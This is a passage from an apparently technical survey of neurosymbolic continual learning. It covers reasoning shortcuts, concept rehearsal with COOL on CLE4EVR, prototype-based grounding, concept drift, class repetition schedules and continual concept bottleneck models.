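A rule prevents shortcuts if every combination of concepts has its own label. With two yes-or-no concepts, coded as 0 or 1, the label 2*C*₁ + *C*₂ takes a different value for each of the four combinations. The label "*C*₁ or *C*₂" is the same for three of them, so a model can confuse those three and still predict the label correctly. For sums of digits, a second label can remove the ambiguity. If the model also had to predict the product of the two digits, a 4 and a 6 would have the labels 10 and 24, which no other pair of digits has.

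More varied data remove shortcuts in digit sums, but with some rules even complete data are not enough. The tutorial's main example is a car that must stop if it sees a pedestrian or a red light. A network that confuses the two takes the right action in every possible scene. The error becomes dangerous when the rules change. For instance, an ambulance that may pass red lights in an emergency would drive on when there were people in the road.

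*Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) distinguishes unintended meanings like these from a simpler failure, in which the model satisfies the rules trivially. For example, a model can obey "if there is a pedestrian, stop" by never detecting a pedestrian. This is a particular risk when rules provide most of the supervision, but less of a risk in MNAdd-Shortcut because the model must reproduce the sum for every example.

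Changing the loss can also rule out some shortcuts. A reconstruction penalty, for instance, trains the model so that a second network can redraw each picture from the predicted concepts. It would penalize the shortcuts in rows *k* = 2 to 5, where different digits share a reading. In row *k* = 1, the five even digits have five different readings, so the penalty could not detect the error during the first task. It could do so only after the second task brought in real 9s, and only if replay kept the 4s in the training data, because the second network would then have to draw both a 4 and a 9 from the same concept. Reconstruction is also much harder for street scenes than for digits.

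The number of possible mappings also depends on whether the network processes the two pictures together or separately. If it processed them together, it could assign any two digits with the right sum to each pair of pictures. Seven ordered pairs of digits make 6, nine make 10 and seven make 12. The four training combinations would then allow 7 × 9 × 9 × 7 = 3,969 mappings, even if each combination appeared in only one order. Processing the pictures separately reduces this to six.

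The tutorial describes a guarantee by Wang and colleagues (2023) for networks that read each input separately. If the rule gives a different label to each doubled concept, a low enough error on the labels implies a low error on the concepts. Digit sums meet this condition, because 3+3 and 4+4 differ. The "exclusive or" of two bits, which is 1 when they differ, does not, because 0 with 0 and 1 with 1 both give 0. With two inputs, however, the bound on the concept error shrinks only with the square root of the label error, so reducing the label error by a factor of 100 tightens the bound by a factor of only ten. The guarantee also requires doubled digits in the data, and the first task of MNAdd-Shortcut has none.

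### How to detect them

A model that uses a shortcut can answer every test example from the training distribution correctly, so the shortcut cannot be detected from ordinary test accuracy. If some concept annotations are available, the simplest check is to measure concept accuracy.

Another measure, concept collapse, is 1 minus the ratio of the number of concept values the model predicts to the number of true ones. It does not detect shortcuts that only shuffle the concepts. After the first task, a network in the row *k* = 1 uses five readings for five digits, so its collapse is zero. After the second task, it uses the same five readings for ten digits, and its collapse rises to 0.5. Depending on the order of the tasks, a shortcut may therefore go undetected until later data arrive.

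A designer can also look for shortcuts before training. A tool called countrss turns the rules and the training combinations into a logical formula whose solutions correspond to the possible mappings. It estimates the number of solutions rather than counting them exactly, because the number of candidate mappings grows extremely fast with the number of concepts. The tool assumes that the network processes each object separately. In continual learning, the combinations in future tasks are usually unknown, so the designer would have to repeat the estimate as tasks arrive.

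*Constraint-Based Analysis* addresses the narrower question of whether a given set of rules admits any shortcuts and how much computation it takes to find out. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* describes such a check, along with a simpler condition that every shortcut-free problem must meet: swapping two concept values never turns one valid mapping into another. Meeting this condition does not rule out shortcuts. The two tasks of MNAdd-Shortcut together meet it but still have five shortcuts. They meet it because moving from one row of the table to another changes the readings of all five even digits, which no single swap can do.

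Without concept annotations, one can train several networks to high label accuracy and compare their concept predictions. If they disagree, at least one has learned a shortcut. Agreement is weaker evidence that they have learned the right concepts, since they could all mistake a 4 for a 9 because the two look alike. The bears method therefore trains its networks to differ, and 5 to 10 are enough in practice.

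A single network usually gives no warning that its concepts are wrong, partly because of how DeepProbLog combines probabilities. Suppose a network is undecided between the correct row and *k* = 1. For a picture of a 4 and a picture of a 6, it should give a probability of one half to "4 and 6" and one half to "9 and 1", both of which make 10. But DeepProbLog treats the two digits as independent. If the network gives one half each to 4 and 9 for the first picture, and one half each to 6 and 1 for the second, all four pairs get a quarter, including "4 and 1" and "9 and 6", which don't make 10. The probability of the sum 10 is then only one half, and the loss is 0.69 instead of zero. Training therefore pushes the network to become certain of one row, whether or not it is the right one.

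Averaging the predictions of several separately trained networks avoids this penalty, because each network can predict its own row with certainty. The average is uncertain about exactly the digits that the sums do not determine, so a person can annotate those first. In MNAdd-Shortcut, two networks that predicted different values for the 4 would be enough to show that it needed annotation.

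## Concept rehearsal when every task brings new shapes and colours

The rule in CLE4EVR, the third benchmark of Marconato and colleagues, only compares two objects, so the labels never identify an object's colour or shape. Addition, by contrast, at least relates each digit to a number. CLE4EVR is also purely concept-incremental, meaning that every task brings new colours and shapes but the possible answers stay the same.

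### Two objects and four answers

Each picture is a computer-rendered scene with two objects on a light-grey background. The model must decide whether they have the same colour, the same shape, both or neither. The objects also differ in size and material, which don't affect the answer. The ten colours and ten shapes are divided among five tasks without overlap.

| Task | Colours | Shapes |
|---|---|---|
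| 1 | red, grey | sphere, cube |
| 2 | green, blue | cylinder, tetrahedron |
| 3 | brown, purple | cone, triangular prism |
| 4 | yellow, cyan | pyramid, toroid |
| 5 | orange, pink | diamond, star prism |

Each task has 1,100 pictures for training, 100 for validation and 500 for testing. An object detector finds the two objects in a picture and cuts each one out. A small network processes each cut-out separately and outputs one set of probabilities for the ten colours and another for the ten shapes. DeepProbLog then applies the comparison rule to these probabilities. The network has all 20 outputs from the start, so the designer must know in advance how many colours and shapes will arrive.

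### Why blue can take the place of red

DeepProbLog calculates the probability that the two objects have the same colour as

*P*(same colour) = sum of *p*₁(*i*) × *p*₂(*i*) over all colours *i*

where *p*₁(*i*) and *p*₂(*i*) are the probabilities that the first and second objects have colour *i*. Suppose the network gives the first object 0.9 for red and 0.1 for grey, and the second 0.2 for red and 0.8 for grey. The probability of the same colour is then 0.18 + 0.08 = 0.26. If the network used its red output for grey objects and its grey output for red ones, the same two terms would appear in the opposite order, and the total would still be 0.26. The loss therefore cannot distinguish the right names from the swapped ones.

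Within a task, the network only has to give the two colours different outputs. It can do this in 10 × 9 = 90 ways, which makes 90⁵ ≈ 5.9 billion ways over the five tasks. Only one of them names every colour correctly. The same count applies to the shapes, whereas the even digits of MNAdd-Shortcut had only six possible readings.

Some of the wrong assignments only rename the colours. A model that labels every red object "green" and every green object "red" will still compare any two objects correctly. Other assignments cause errors because they merge colours. A network that has learned to separate red from grey can classify blue as red and green as grey in the next task. It will still answer every question in both tasks correctly, because no picture shows a blue object beside a red one. If it is later given such a picture, it will answer that the colours are the same. To keep ten colours apart,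 the training data would have to contrast all 45 pairs, but the five tasks contrast only five. Replay adds no pairs, since each stored picture comes from a single task.

The out-of-distribution test consists of 300 pictures that combine objects from different tasks, such as a red cube and a pink diamond, and the right answer is always "neither". A model that reuses the same two colour outputs and two shape outputs for every task will predict matching colours in about half of these pictures and matching shapes in about half, so it will answer "neither" about 25% of the time. A model that always answered "neither" would score 100%, so the score is hard to interpret without the concept accuracy.

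### Results

Marconato and colleagues gave the replay methods a buffer of 250 pictures and trained for 50 epochs on each task. The table shows final accuracy in percent. The annotations give the correct colour and shape of both objects in a picture. One percent of the training set is about 12 pictures per task.

| Method | Annotated pictures | Labels | Concepts | Out-of-distribution labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
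| Plain fine-tuning | none | 44.9 | 9.2 | 25.0 |
| Experience replay | none | 85.3 | 10.2 | 26.3 |
| DER++ | none | 85.5 | 11.1 | 23.2 |
| COOL | none | 70.7 | 8.5 | 25.6 |
| Experience replay | 1% | 72.8 | 20.5 | 28.8 |
| DER++ | 1% | 83.0 | 20.9 | 32.4 |
| COOL | 1% | 83.2 | 85.9 | 91.1 |
| DER++ | 10% | 81.3 | 20.1 | 28.4 |
| COOL | 10% | 85.2 | 87.9 | 91.9 |

Without annotations, every method scored about 10% on the concepts, as expected from a model that names concepts arbitrarily. The out-of-distribution scores were close to the 25% expected from a model that reuses the same few outputs. COOL, which also replays concept predictions, did no better on either measure and scored 15 points lower than DER++ on the labels. Rehearsal can only preserve concepts that a model has already learned, so it cannot find the right ones.

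Annotations were not enough on their own either. With 1% of the pictures annotated, DER++ had almost the same label accuracy as COOL but a concept accuracy of 20.9%. A model that assigned every object one of the two newest colours and one of the two newest shapes would score about the same, since there were ten colours and ten shapes in total. Only COOL, which combined annotations with concept rehearsal, kept the older concepts. Ten times as many annotations raised COOL's concept accuracy by only two points.

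Annotations even lowered the label accuracy of experience replay, from 85.3% with none to 72.8% with 1% and 66.8% with 10%. One plausible reason is that a network without annotations can use the same two colour outputs in every task, so it has little to unlearn. Annotated examples force it to switch to new outputs in each task, and 250 old pictures labelled only "same" or "different" may not be enough to keep the old colours separate.

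The best label accuracies all lie between 85.2% and 85.5% and barely vary between runs, so something other than forgetting probably limits them. The object detector is a likely cause. Marconato and colleagues fine-tuned it on the first task's spheres and cubes, then froze it, and they count a test picture as wrong if the detector finds fewer than two objects.

COOL improves concept accuracy with little extra computation, and its main expense is annotation. An epoch on CLE4EVR took 0.44 seconds with COOL, 0.41 with DER and 0.48 with DER++. The buffer took up 1.59 MB with both COOL and DER++, of which the images accounted for 1.57 MB.

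### How many annotations are necessary

The main objection to COOL is that concept annotations are often missing. Marconato and colleagues accept this limitation but reply that COOL doesn't need annotations when the rules and the data already determine the concepts, as in MNAdd-Seq. Otherwise, they argue, the learner needs information beyond labels and rules to identify the right concepts, and in many cases annotating only some of the concepts is enough.

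This last point holds for MNAdd-Shortcut, where naming the digit 4 determines all the other even digits, but it does not help much with CLE4EVR. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* gives bounds on how many concepts someone must name, assuming that each concept has its own output. If *m* assignments fit the rules and there are *r* outputs, someone must name at least log*ᵣ*(*m*) concepts, rounded up, and at most the number of concepts on which the assignments differ. For the ten colours of CLE4EVR, *m* is 10!, or about 3.6 million, so the bounds are 7 and 10. The exact number is nine, since naming one colour only rules out its output for the others.

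However, a single picture can show several concepts. A red sphere beside a grey cube covers all four concepts of the first task, so five well-chosen pictures could cover the whole benchmark. A network usually needs more than one example to recognise a colour or shape reliably, and COOL used about 60 pictures, still a small share of the 5,500.

Every task that brings new concepts needs new concept annotations. In CLE4EVR these require no manual work, because the rendering software already has each object's colour and shape. With medical scans, a specialist would have to provide them each time.

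Several methods obtain the missing information from other sources. *Tree of Concepts* fits a decision tree to the first batch of medical records and treats each leaf as a concept, defined by the rules that lead to it. The tree can then annotate later records automatically, but it is frozen after the first batch and so cannot add new concepts. *Building Intelligent Agents with Neuro-Symbolic Concepts* (2025) describes a system that learns a new visual concept from one or a few pictures and accompanying sentences. Some sentences identify the object in the picture, while others relate the new concept to known ones, as in "X is a kind of Y". The system chooses a representation that fits both the pictures and these relations.

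Other methods add constraints instead of annotations. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* matches concepts to outputs one to one. In CLE4EVR this would prevent blue from sharing an output with red, but it would still leave 3.6 million ways to name the colours. A learner would also have to enforce this matching across tasks, without pictures of most of the other colours. *Soft Ontology Priors over Latent Concept Posteriors for Weakly Supervised Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (2026) trains only on task labels and uses an ontology, a formal description of how concepts are related, to make some combinations of concepts more likely than others. This could help where concepts have distinctive relations, but it is hard to see how an ontology would distinguish orange from pink.

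### One labelled example per concept

Prototype networks make better use of each annotation. *Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) applies them to neuro-symbolic models. The prototype of a concept is the average of the network's features for its labelled examples. The model compares a new picture with each prototype and turns the squared distances into probabilities with the formula that Li, Dong and Hu used for classes, so the concept with the nearest prototype gets the highest probability. If the squared distance is 1 to the prototype for 4 and 3 to the prototype for 9, and all other prototypes are far away, the model gives the picture a probability of 0.88 of being a 4 and 0.12 of being a 9.

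During training, the network learns to classify the labelled examples correctly and to make predictions that satisfy the rules on all the other pictures. An ordinary network can change the meaning of an output by adjusting the weights of its last layer. A prototype has no such weights, because the model calculates it from the labelled examples. To read 4s as 9s, the network would have to move the features of ordinary 4s away from those of the labelled 4 and towards those of the labelled 9, even though ordinary 4s look much more like the labelled 4.

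The main test was MNIST-EvenOdd, a benchmark closely related to MNAdd-Shortcut. Its training pairs contain two even or two odd digits, and all of them are available at once. The measure was F1, which combines how often the model's predictions of a concept are right with what share of that concept's true examples it finds, averaged over the concepts. With one labelled picture per digit, DeepProbLog's concept F1 rose from 4% to 96%. When DeepProbLog instead pretrained on the labelled pictures and more than 150 altered copies of them, it reached only 55%, and results varied widely between runs.

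The same paper also labelled every picture of a 4 or a 9, the two digits that the network tends to confuse. In theory, these labels should be enough to determine the concepts, but DeepProbLog's concept F1 remained at 1%. Adding a penalty that discourages the model from using only a few of its outputs raised the F1 to 96%. Annotations that are sufficient in theory may therefore not be enough for the network to learn the concepts.

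On Kand-Logic, where the labels depend on patterns of shapes and colours, prototypes raised DeepProbLog's F1 from 25% to 94%, but pretraining on the labelled examples raised it to 91%, so the prototypes themselves added little. F1 fell to 65% when one concept had no labelled example and to 42% when two had none. For such concepts, the model places a prototype at random near the average of the known ones. On BDD-OIA, a set of driving scenes, 126 annotated pictures raised F1 only from 8% to 16%, about as much as the variation between runs. The evidence that one example is enough therefore comes from simple pictures, in which all examples of a concept look much alike.

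### Soft symbol grounding

Galván-López, Upreti and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts*, keep the prototypes but change how the model learns from the rules. In the 2025 method, someone has to turn the rules of each new problem into a loss function. The new method, Soft-PNet, instead generates a list of concept combinations before training and looks up those that fit each label. For example, if the label says that two digits add up to 10, there are nine combinations, from 1+9 to 9+1.

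Suppose the pictures show a 4 and a 6, and the model is comparing three of these combinations. Based on the prototypes, the probabilities for the first picture are 0.6 for 4, 0.3 for 9 and 0.1 for 5. For the second, they are 0.7 for 6, 0.2 for 1 and 0.1 for 5.

| Combination | Score | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| 4 + 6 | 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42 | 86% |
| 9 + 1 | 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 | 12% |
| 5 + 5 | 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 | 2% |

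The shares become the training targets, so the model learns to raise the probability of a 4 in the first picture from 0.60 towards 0.86. A temperature setting can make the targets sharper or more even. At each step the method tries replacing combinations in the working set with others that fit the label. It always accepts a replacement with a higher score and sometimes accepts one with a lower score, which helps it move away from a poor starting set.

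Without the labelled examples to show the model what the digits look like, its initial scores would be arbitrary, and this procedure would reinforce whichever reading happened to score highest. On MNIST-EvenOdd, an earlier version of soft grounding without prototypes read 27% of digits correctly, while Soft-PNet read 96%. When Galván-López and colleagues removed the prototypes from Soft-PNet in a test on small Sudoku boards, its F1 for telling valid boards from invalid ones fell from 88% to 32%. When they kept the prototypes but allowed only one candidate combination per example, F1 fell from 88% to 3%.

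The comparison with the 2025 prototype method also shows how unstable learning from a single example can be. *Right for the Right Reasons* reports 98% concept accuracy on MNIST-EvenOdd for the version trained with semantic loss. When Galván-López and colleagues ran that version with ten random seeds, they got 85%, with a standard deviation of 17 points, because some runs still fell into shortcuts. Soft-PNet scored 96%, with a standard deviation of 6 points. On Kand-Logic and the Sudoku boards, the two methods were about equally accurate. Soft-PNet took 14% to 50% less time per epoch.

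Both papers show how to learn concepts from few labels, but neither tested its method on a sequence of tasks, so the results don't show whether a model would retain those concepts. The two approaches could be combined with COOL, since each new task in CLE4EVR would need only one labelled example per colour and shape. Prototypes might also reduce forgetting, because the model could store the labelled pictures and recalculate the prototypes as the network changes, much as iCaRL does with its class averages. But the network could overfit those few pictures, as networks that use small replay buffers do. The weak results with unlabelled concepts suggest that a new task would still need at least one labelled example of each new concept.

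### If a concept changes its meaning

COOL depends on the assumption that the meaning of a concept never changes. Marconato and colleagues consider this natural, because people use concepts as a shared vocabulary across different problems. For example, a pedestrian on the road rules out a route in any weather.

Definitions change in practice. Suppose a clinic lowers its threshold for high blood pressure from 140 to 130. The buffer may contain a patient whose reading of 135 was stored with the concept prediction "not high". COOL then penalises the model for learning the new definition. If the stored label depends on blood pressure, it may also be out of date, in which case ordinary replay adds to the problem. COOL's theoretical guarantee would still hold, but it would only ensure good performance on the old tasks under the old definitions.

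A related problem occurs when a concept keeps its meaning but its appearance changes, as when a car maker introduces a new model. The stored pictures are still correct, but they no longer represent what the learner will see. Ashrafee, Kozal and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Continual Learning under Concept Drift with Adaptive Memory Realignment*, tested this with ordinary image classifiers, bringing back old classes with heavily altered pictures while new classes arrived. Their "concepts" are classes, and they did not test COOL, but their results apply to the replay buffer that COOL uses.

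They found that larger buffers made the damage worse. They suggest that a model with a small buffer forgets more of the old appearance and so adapts more easily. Reservoir sampling adds to the problem because it replaces old pictures slowly. If 50,000 pictures have passed through the sampler and 5,000 new ones arrive, each stored picture has a 91% chance of staying in the buffer, whether or not it is out of date.

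When a class returns, the method measures how uncertain a fixed pretrained network is about the stored pictures of that class and about the new ones. If the two sets of uncertainties differ by more than a threshold, it replaces the stored pictures with the new ones. This restored accuracy about as well as retraining on a full set of new labelled pictures, and needed far fewer labels.

Doing the same for concepts would be harder. A stored picture usually shows several concepts, so deleting it because one has changed also removes correct information about the others. The check also requires the class of each new picture, but in neuro-symbolic models most pictures have only a label for the final answer. A change in a concept's meaning may not affect those labels. If a later version of CLE4EVR counted cyan as a kind of blue, the change would show in the labels only for pictures with a cyan object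 beside a blue one.

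## Replay when old classes return on a known schedule

In nearly all benchmarks so far, a class never comes back once its task is over. *A Practical Guide to Streaming Continual Learning* (2026) traces this convention to the field's early focus on forgetting, which is worst when new classes replace the old ones completely. In practice, old classes often return. Tscheschner, Veas and Masana (2025), in *Incremental Learning with Repetition via Pseudo-Feature Projection*, give the example of a camera that inspects products on a production line and keeps seeing flawless items and common defects. Each return lets the model rehearse the old class without having stored any data. However, the learner can't control what comes back or when, as it can in replay.

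### Generating sequences with repeated classes

*Is Class-Incremental Enough for Continual Learning?* (2021) used the name "class-incremental with repetition" for settings where old classes return. In *Class-Incremental Learning with Repetition* (2023), Hemati, Cossu and colleagues built two generators that turn an ordinary labelled dataset into a sequence with repeated classes.

The first generator gives each task a fixed number of slots and fills each slot with pictures of one class. Every picture appears exactly once in the sequence. With the ten MNIST digits, five tasks and two slots per task, this produces the usual class-incremental benchmark. With four slots per task there are 20 slots, so each digit appears in two of the five tasks, with half of its pictures in each. With ten slots per task, every task contains every digit.

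The second generator can produce sequences of any length because it may reuse pictures. It draws each class's first task from a probability distribution, then gives the class a fixed probability of returning in each later task. If this return probability is 0, no class returns, and if it is 1, every task contains all the classes seen so far. With 100 classes and a return probability of 0.2, a late task contains about 20 classes, and a given class has about a 1% chance of being absent from 20 tasks in a row.

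### How much forgetting falls

Hemati and colleagues used the second generator to make a sequence of 500 tasks from CIFAR-100, with a return probability of 0.2. Early on, plain fine-tuning forgot a class completely as soon as a task left it out, but the drop in accuracy on absent classes shrank as training continued. Replay with 2,000 stored images was about 25 points ahead of plain fine-tuning after 100 tasks, but only 7 points ahead after 500, because replay had levelled off while fine-tuning kept improving. *Challenging Common Assumptions about Catastrophic Forgetting* (2022) also found that plain fine-tuning accumulates knowledge over long sequences with recurring classes, which the short standard benchmarks do not reveal.

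*Multi-Scale Structural Features for Continual, Comprehensible Visual Recognition* (2026) points out that the more often every class returns, the more the sequence resembles ordinary training on shuffled data. However, in *NeuMoSync* (2026), most of the existing methods tested soon stopped improving when the same task came back, although their accuracy did not fall.

Repetition can also change which method is best. *Continual Learning in the Presence of Repetition* (Hemati, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2024) reports on a competition with sequences of 50 CIFAR-100 tasks, in which entrants could not store images. It also gives the finalists' results on a standard sequence of 20 tasks with five new classes each. The table gives final accuracy in percent.

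| Method | With repetition | Without repetition |
|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 7.8 | 1.7 |
| Replay, 200 pictures | 9.9 | 3.7 |
| Replay, 2,000 pictures | 21.9 | 25.4 |
| DWGRNet (finalist) | 40.9 | 7.6 |
| Horde (finalist) | 41.1 | 3.4 |
| HAT-CIR (winner) | 62.8 | 24.3 |
| All data at once | 65.1 | 65.1 |

With repetition, the winner did nearly as well as training on all the data at once. Without it, replay with 2,000 pictures beat all three finalists. The finalists train several networks on different tasks and combine their outputs, and HAT-CIR trained two for each of the 50 tasks. When classes return, they appear beside many different classes, which probably gives the networks more varied features. HAT-CIR's 100 networks almost certainly take up more memory than 2,000 tiny pictures, so the comparison with replay is not fair. The result for plain fine-tuning also shows that repetition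 offers little protection against forgetting in a sequence of only 50 tasks.

### Keeping room for rare classes

Rare classes depend on the replay buffer much more than classes that return often. Hemati and colleagues (2023) proposed frequency-aware replay, which counts the tasks in which each class has appeared and gives the class a share of the buffer inversely proportional to that count. If a rare class has not yet supplied enough images to fill its share, images of more common classes fill the remaining slots.

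Suppose a buffer has room for 2,000 pictures, and 90 of 100 classes appear in every task while the other ten appear in a tenth of the tasks. Reservoir sampling, which keeps a random sample of everything seen, would hold about 2 pictures of each rare class and 22 of each common one. An equal split would hold 20 of every class, and the frequency-aware rule would hold about 105 of each rare class and 11 of each common one.

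Hemati and colleagues tested this mix of rare and common classes on CIFAR-100. The first results column covers the classes missing from the last task, all of them rare because the common classes appear in every task.

| Method | Accuracy on missing classes (%) | Accuracy on all classes (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 5.0 | 58.0 |
| Replay, reservoir sampling | 11.4 | 57.7 |
| Replay, equal split | 30.9 | 59.5 |
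| Replay, frequency-aware | 52.2 | 60.8 |

On the missing classes, the frequency-aware rule is more than four times as accurate as replay with reservoir sampling. Judged by overall accuracy alone, reservoir sampling looks useless and the rule looks like a small refinement. The rule sometimes slightly reduces accuracy on other classes. Combined with another replay method, ER-ACE, it raised accuracy on missing classes from 52.1% with an equal split to 75.3%, but overall accuracy fell from 61.2% to 60.7%.

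The rule assumes that classes which have been rare will stay rare. A learner that knew the schedule would not have to guess.

### Writing a schedule as a rule

LTLZinc, the benchmark generator by Lorello and colleagues, lets an experimenter write the schedule as a rule in linear temporal logic, a formal language that describes the order of events with operators such as "next", "always" and "until". Under one of their rules, the digit 0 appears in exactly one task, which cannot be the first.

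The generator converts the rule into an automaton, a set of states with permitted moves between them. For this rule, the automaton works as follows:

| Current state | If the next task shows other digits | If the next task shows 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Move to "waiting" | Breaks the rule |
| Waiting | Stay | Move to "done" |
| Done | Stay | Breaks the rule |

The generator samples random paths through the automaton, one move per task, and keeps only those that end in "done". It then draws pictures that fit each move. In a sequence of ten tasks, the 0s can therefore appear in any one task from the second to the tenth, and the other tasks contain only the digits 1 to 9. A different random seed gives a different order that obeys the same rule. The standard class-incremental benchmark is a special case whose rule lists which classes come in each task.

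A second rule makes classes recur. A task shows the digits 0 to 2 exactly when the next task contains no digits from 3 to 5 and the task after that does. No task can show both groups, because the rule applies to every picture in a task and each picture shows one digit. Except at the start and end of the sequence, the task after one with 0 to 2 always has only 6 to 9, and then 3 to 5 return. The shortest cycle is 3–5, 0–2, 6–9, 3–5.

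### Four sequences and three kinds of strategy

Lorello and colleagues call this setting class-continual learning, because classes may return. They applied each rule to MNIST and to CIFAR-100, which gives four sequences with 800 training pictures per task:

- On MNIST, the digit 0 appears in one of ten tasks.
- On MNIST, the groups 0–2 and 3–5 recur over 20 tasks.
- On CIFAR-100, the 15 plant classes appear in one of 50 tasks.
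- On CIFAR-100, 15 classes of indoor objects and 20 classes of outdoor things, including vehicles, recur over 50 tasks.

For MNIST, the network started from random weights, and for CIFAR-100, it started from weights pretrained on ImageNet. The strategies were replay from a buffer of 500 pictures, distillation, a separate block of units for each part of the schedule, and combinations of these. On MNIST, one version of replay used gradient episodic memory, which blocks weight changes that would increase the loss on stored pictures.

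The learner knows either which of the rule's class groups the current task contains or the current state of the automaton. With three class groups, the buffer has three compartments of 166 pictures. New pictures go into the compartment of the current group, and each training step replays 16 old pictures from the other compartments, so that replay is used for classes missing from the new data. For distillation, the learner keeps a copy of the network for each group or state and imitates the copies for those that are not current. With separate blocks, it freezes the blocks that are not current.

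The table shows the best version of plain training and of replay with each kind of knowledge. Each cell gives final accuracy and then forgetting (how far accuracy ended below its earlier best), both in percent. The figures are averages over nine runs, from three orders and three random seeds. On CIFAR-100, replay with knowledge of the schedule also used separate blocks.

| Sequence and classes measured | Plain training | Replay, no schedule | Replay, class groups | Replay, states |
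|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, rare 0: all digits | 88 / 11 | 88 / 11 | 95 / 3 | 97 / 1 |
| MNIST, rare 0: only 0 | 0 / 100 | 0 / 100 | 71 / 26 | 89 / 9 |
| MNIST, recurring: all digits | 48 / 54 | 46 / 56 | 96 / 3 | 98 / 1 |
| MNIST, recurring: 0 to 5 | 47 / 55 | 46 / 56 | 94 / 4 | 98 / 2 |
| CIFAR-100, rare plants: all classes | 62 / 6 | 62 / 6 | 60 / 5 | 58 / 5 |
| CIFAR-100, rare plants: only plants | 0 / 62 | 0 / 61 | 27 / 25 | 18 / 32 |
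| CIFAR-100, recurring: all classes | 31 / 34 | 31 / 34 | 45 / 15 | 48 / 14 |
| CIFAR-100, recurring: indoor and outdoor | 40 / 39 | 40 / 39 | 51 / 19 | 57 / 16 |

Overall accuracy again hides the forgetting of rare classes. Plain training scored 88% on the first sequence despite forgetting the digit 0 entirely. On the plants sequence, it had the highest overall accuracy but recognised no plants at the end.

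Only the methods with a replay buffer could still classify any of the plants. Separate blocks without replay did no better than plain training on any of the four sequences, and adding distillation to replay made no consistent difference. The pattern on CIFAR-100 stayed the same when Lorello and colleagues froze the pretrained part of the network. In that setting, replay with class groups scored 24% on the plants and 43% overall on the recurring classes, compared with 0% and 30% for plain training.

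### A baseline without any replay

The gaps between replay with and without the schedule, which reach 89 points on the rare digit 0, are probably a poor measure of the value of knowing the schedule. Replay draws only from compartments that are not current. Without a schedule, all the stored pictures belong to a single compartment that is always current, so the method as described has nothing to replay. Consistent with this, replay without a schedule scored within two points of plain training everywhere, whereas Verwimp and colleagues found that ordinary replay greatly improved accuracy on handwritten digits. Measuring the value of the schedule would require a comparison with ordinary replay from the whole buffer, which is missing.

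Comparing the two forms of the schedule is a better test of it. The class groups require little more than a list of which classes belong together, while the state also includes how far the sequence has progressed. This more detailed knowledge had no consistent advantage. On MNIST, the states did better on the rare digit 0, with 89% against 71% for the class groups, although the class-group result varied by 22 points between runs. On the plants, the class groups did better, with 27% against 18% for the states.

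Lorello and colleagues caution that knowing the schedule does not guarantee good results, and that tuning the settings matters just as much. On the recurring CIFAR-100 classes, the methods without a schedule did better than the bad methods with one but worse than the good ones, so the researchers draw no strong conclusion there. They suspect that the pretrained weights made the CIFAR-100 strategies perform more alike. The information about the current group or state came from the benchmark's annotations and was always correct, whereas a real learner might have to infer it. They leave to later work sequences in which the question changes from task to task, such as from adding digits to multiplying them.

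### Rehearsing with foresight

The learner had information about what the current task contained, but none of these strategies used the rule to predict later tasks. In the first MNIST sequence, the rule guarantees that the 0s never return, so a learner that used it could reserve plenty of room for them. In the recurring sequence, a task with the digits 0 to 2 means that 3 to 5 will return two tasks later, so the learner could replay them less in the meantime.

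Some evidence suggests that the timing of replay matters. In *Learn the Time to Learn*, Klasson, Kjellström and Zhang (2022) used a search algorithm to choose which old tasks to replay at each stage, and the resulting schedules could outperform fixed ones. They also trained a policy to make this choice. In new settings, the policy did better than replaying all old tasks equally, without extra computation. However, their method schedules replay, not the natural return of old classes.

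A large network can also adapt to a fixed order without replay. Yang, Jones and colleagues (2024), in *Reawakening knowledge*, trained a language model with about a billion parameters on 100 news articles, one after another, and repeated the same order five times. In the second round, the loss on the first article rose until about the 60th article and then began to fall. By the time the first article returned, the model had recovered more than half of what it had forgotten. When the order changed in every round, the loss kept rising until the article returned.

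Just before the model trained on an article again, its average loss on that article was 1.03 with the fixed order and 1.51 with a shuffled one. Some large image classifiers showed the same kind of recovery, but small models did not. Yang and colleagues suggest that the network learns to represent neighbouring articles in the cycle similarly, so training on one also helps with the next. If the same happens with classes, a large network on a strict cycle would need replay least just before a class returns. Yang and colleagues tested the models on their training material, so the evidence so far concerns memory for particular texts and pictures.

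## Image classifiers with a growing list of concepts: replayed images and synthetic features

Concepts can recur even when classes do not. A model that recognises birds may train on each species only once, but later species share many attributes with earlier ones, such as a yellow crown or webbed feet. The usual dataset for this case is CUB, which has nearly 12,000 photographs of 200 bird species, with attributes labelled by people. Researchers typically divide the species among 4 to 20 training stages, and new species may bring new attributes.

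There are no complete rules for telling species apart, so most models for this case are concept bottleneck models, like the one that did poorly on digit sums.

### Two places to forget

The last layer of a concept bottleneck model, the classifier, scores each species by multiplying a photograph's concept scores by that species' weights and adding the results. If the weights for "duck" are 2 for webbed feet and −1 for a hooked beak, a photograph that scores 0.9 for webbed feet and 0.1 for a hooked beak gets 2 × 0.9 − 1 × 0.1 = 1.7 for "duck".

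As with digit sums, later training can spoil this result by changing either layer. The concept predictors can change, so that the same feet score only 0.1 and the duck score also drops to 0.1. Or the predictors can still detect webbed feet accurately while the classifier's weights for "duck" shrink to zero, because training on songbirds never rewards the answer "duck".

*Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Concept Bottleneck Models* (Marconato, Bontempo and colleagues, 2022) was the first study of forgetting in these models, a year before COOL. It introduced two measures of how much information about the concepts a model loses as training continues. It found that saliency maps, which show the image regions behind a decision, stayed more stable when the model trained with concept annotations. However, the model had the full list of concepts from the start, including those needed only for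 later classes. In *Walking the Web of Concept-Class Relationships in Incrementally Trained Interpretable Models*, Agrawal, Vemuri and colleagues (2025) criticise this assumption as unrealistic.

### Restraining prototypes and freezing concepts

*ICICLE* (Rymarczyk, van de Weijer and colleagues, 2023) uses unnamed concepts. Each concept is a prototype, a vector that stands for a typical image part, such as the wing of one species. Each species has ten prototypes. The network finds the patch of a photograph most similar to each prototype, and a species' score is the sum of its ten similarities. ICICLE stores no photographs. When new species arrive, it adds prototypes for them. It also finds the patch of each new photograph that best matches an old prototype, and penalises any change in that similarity.

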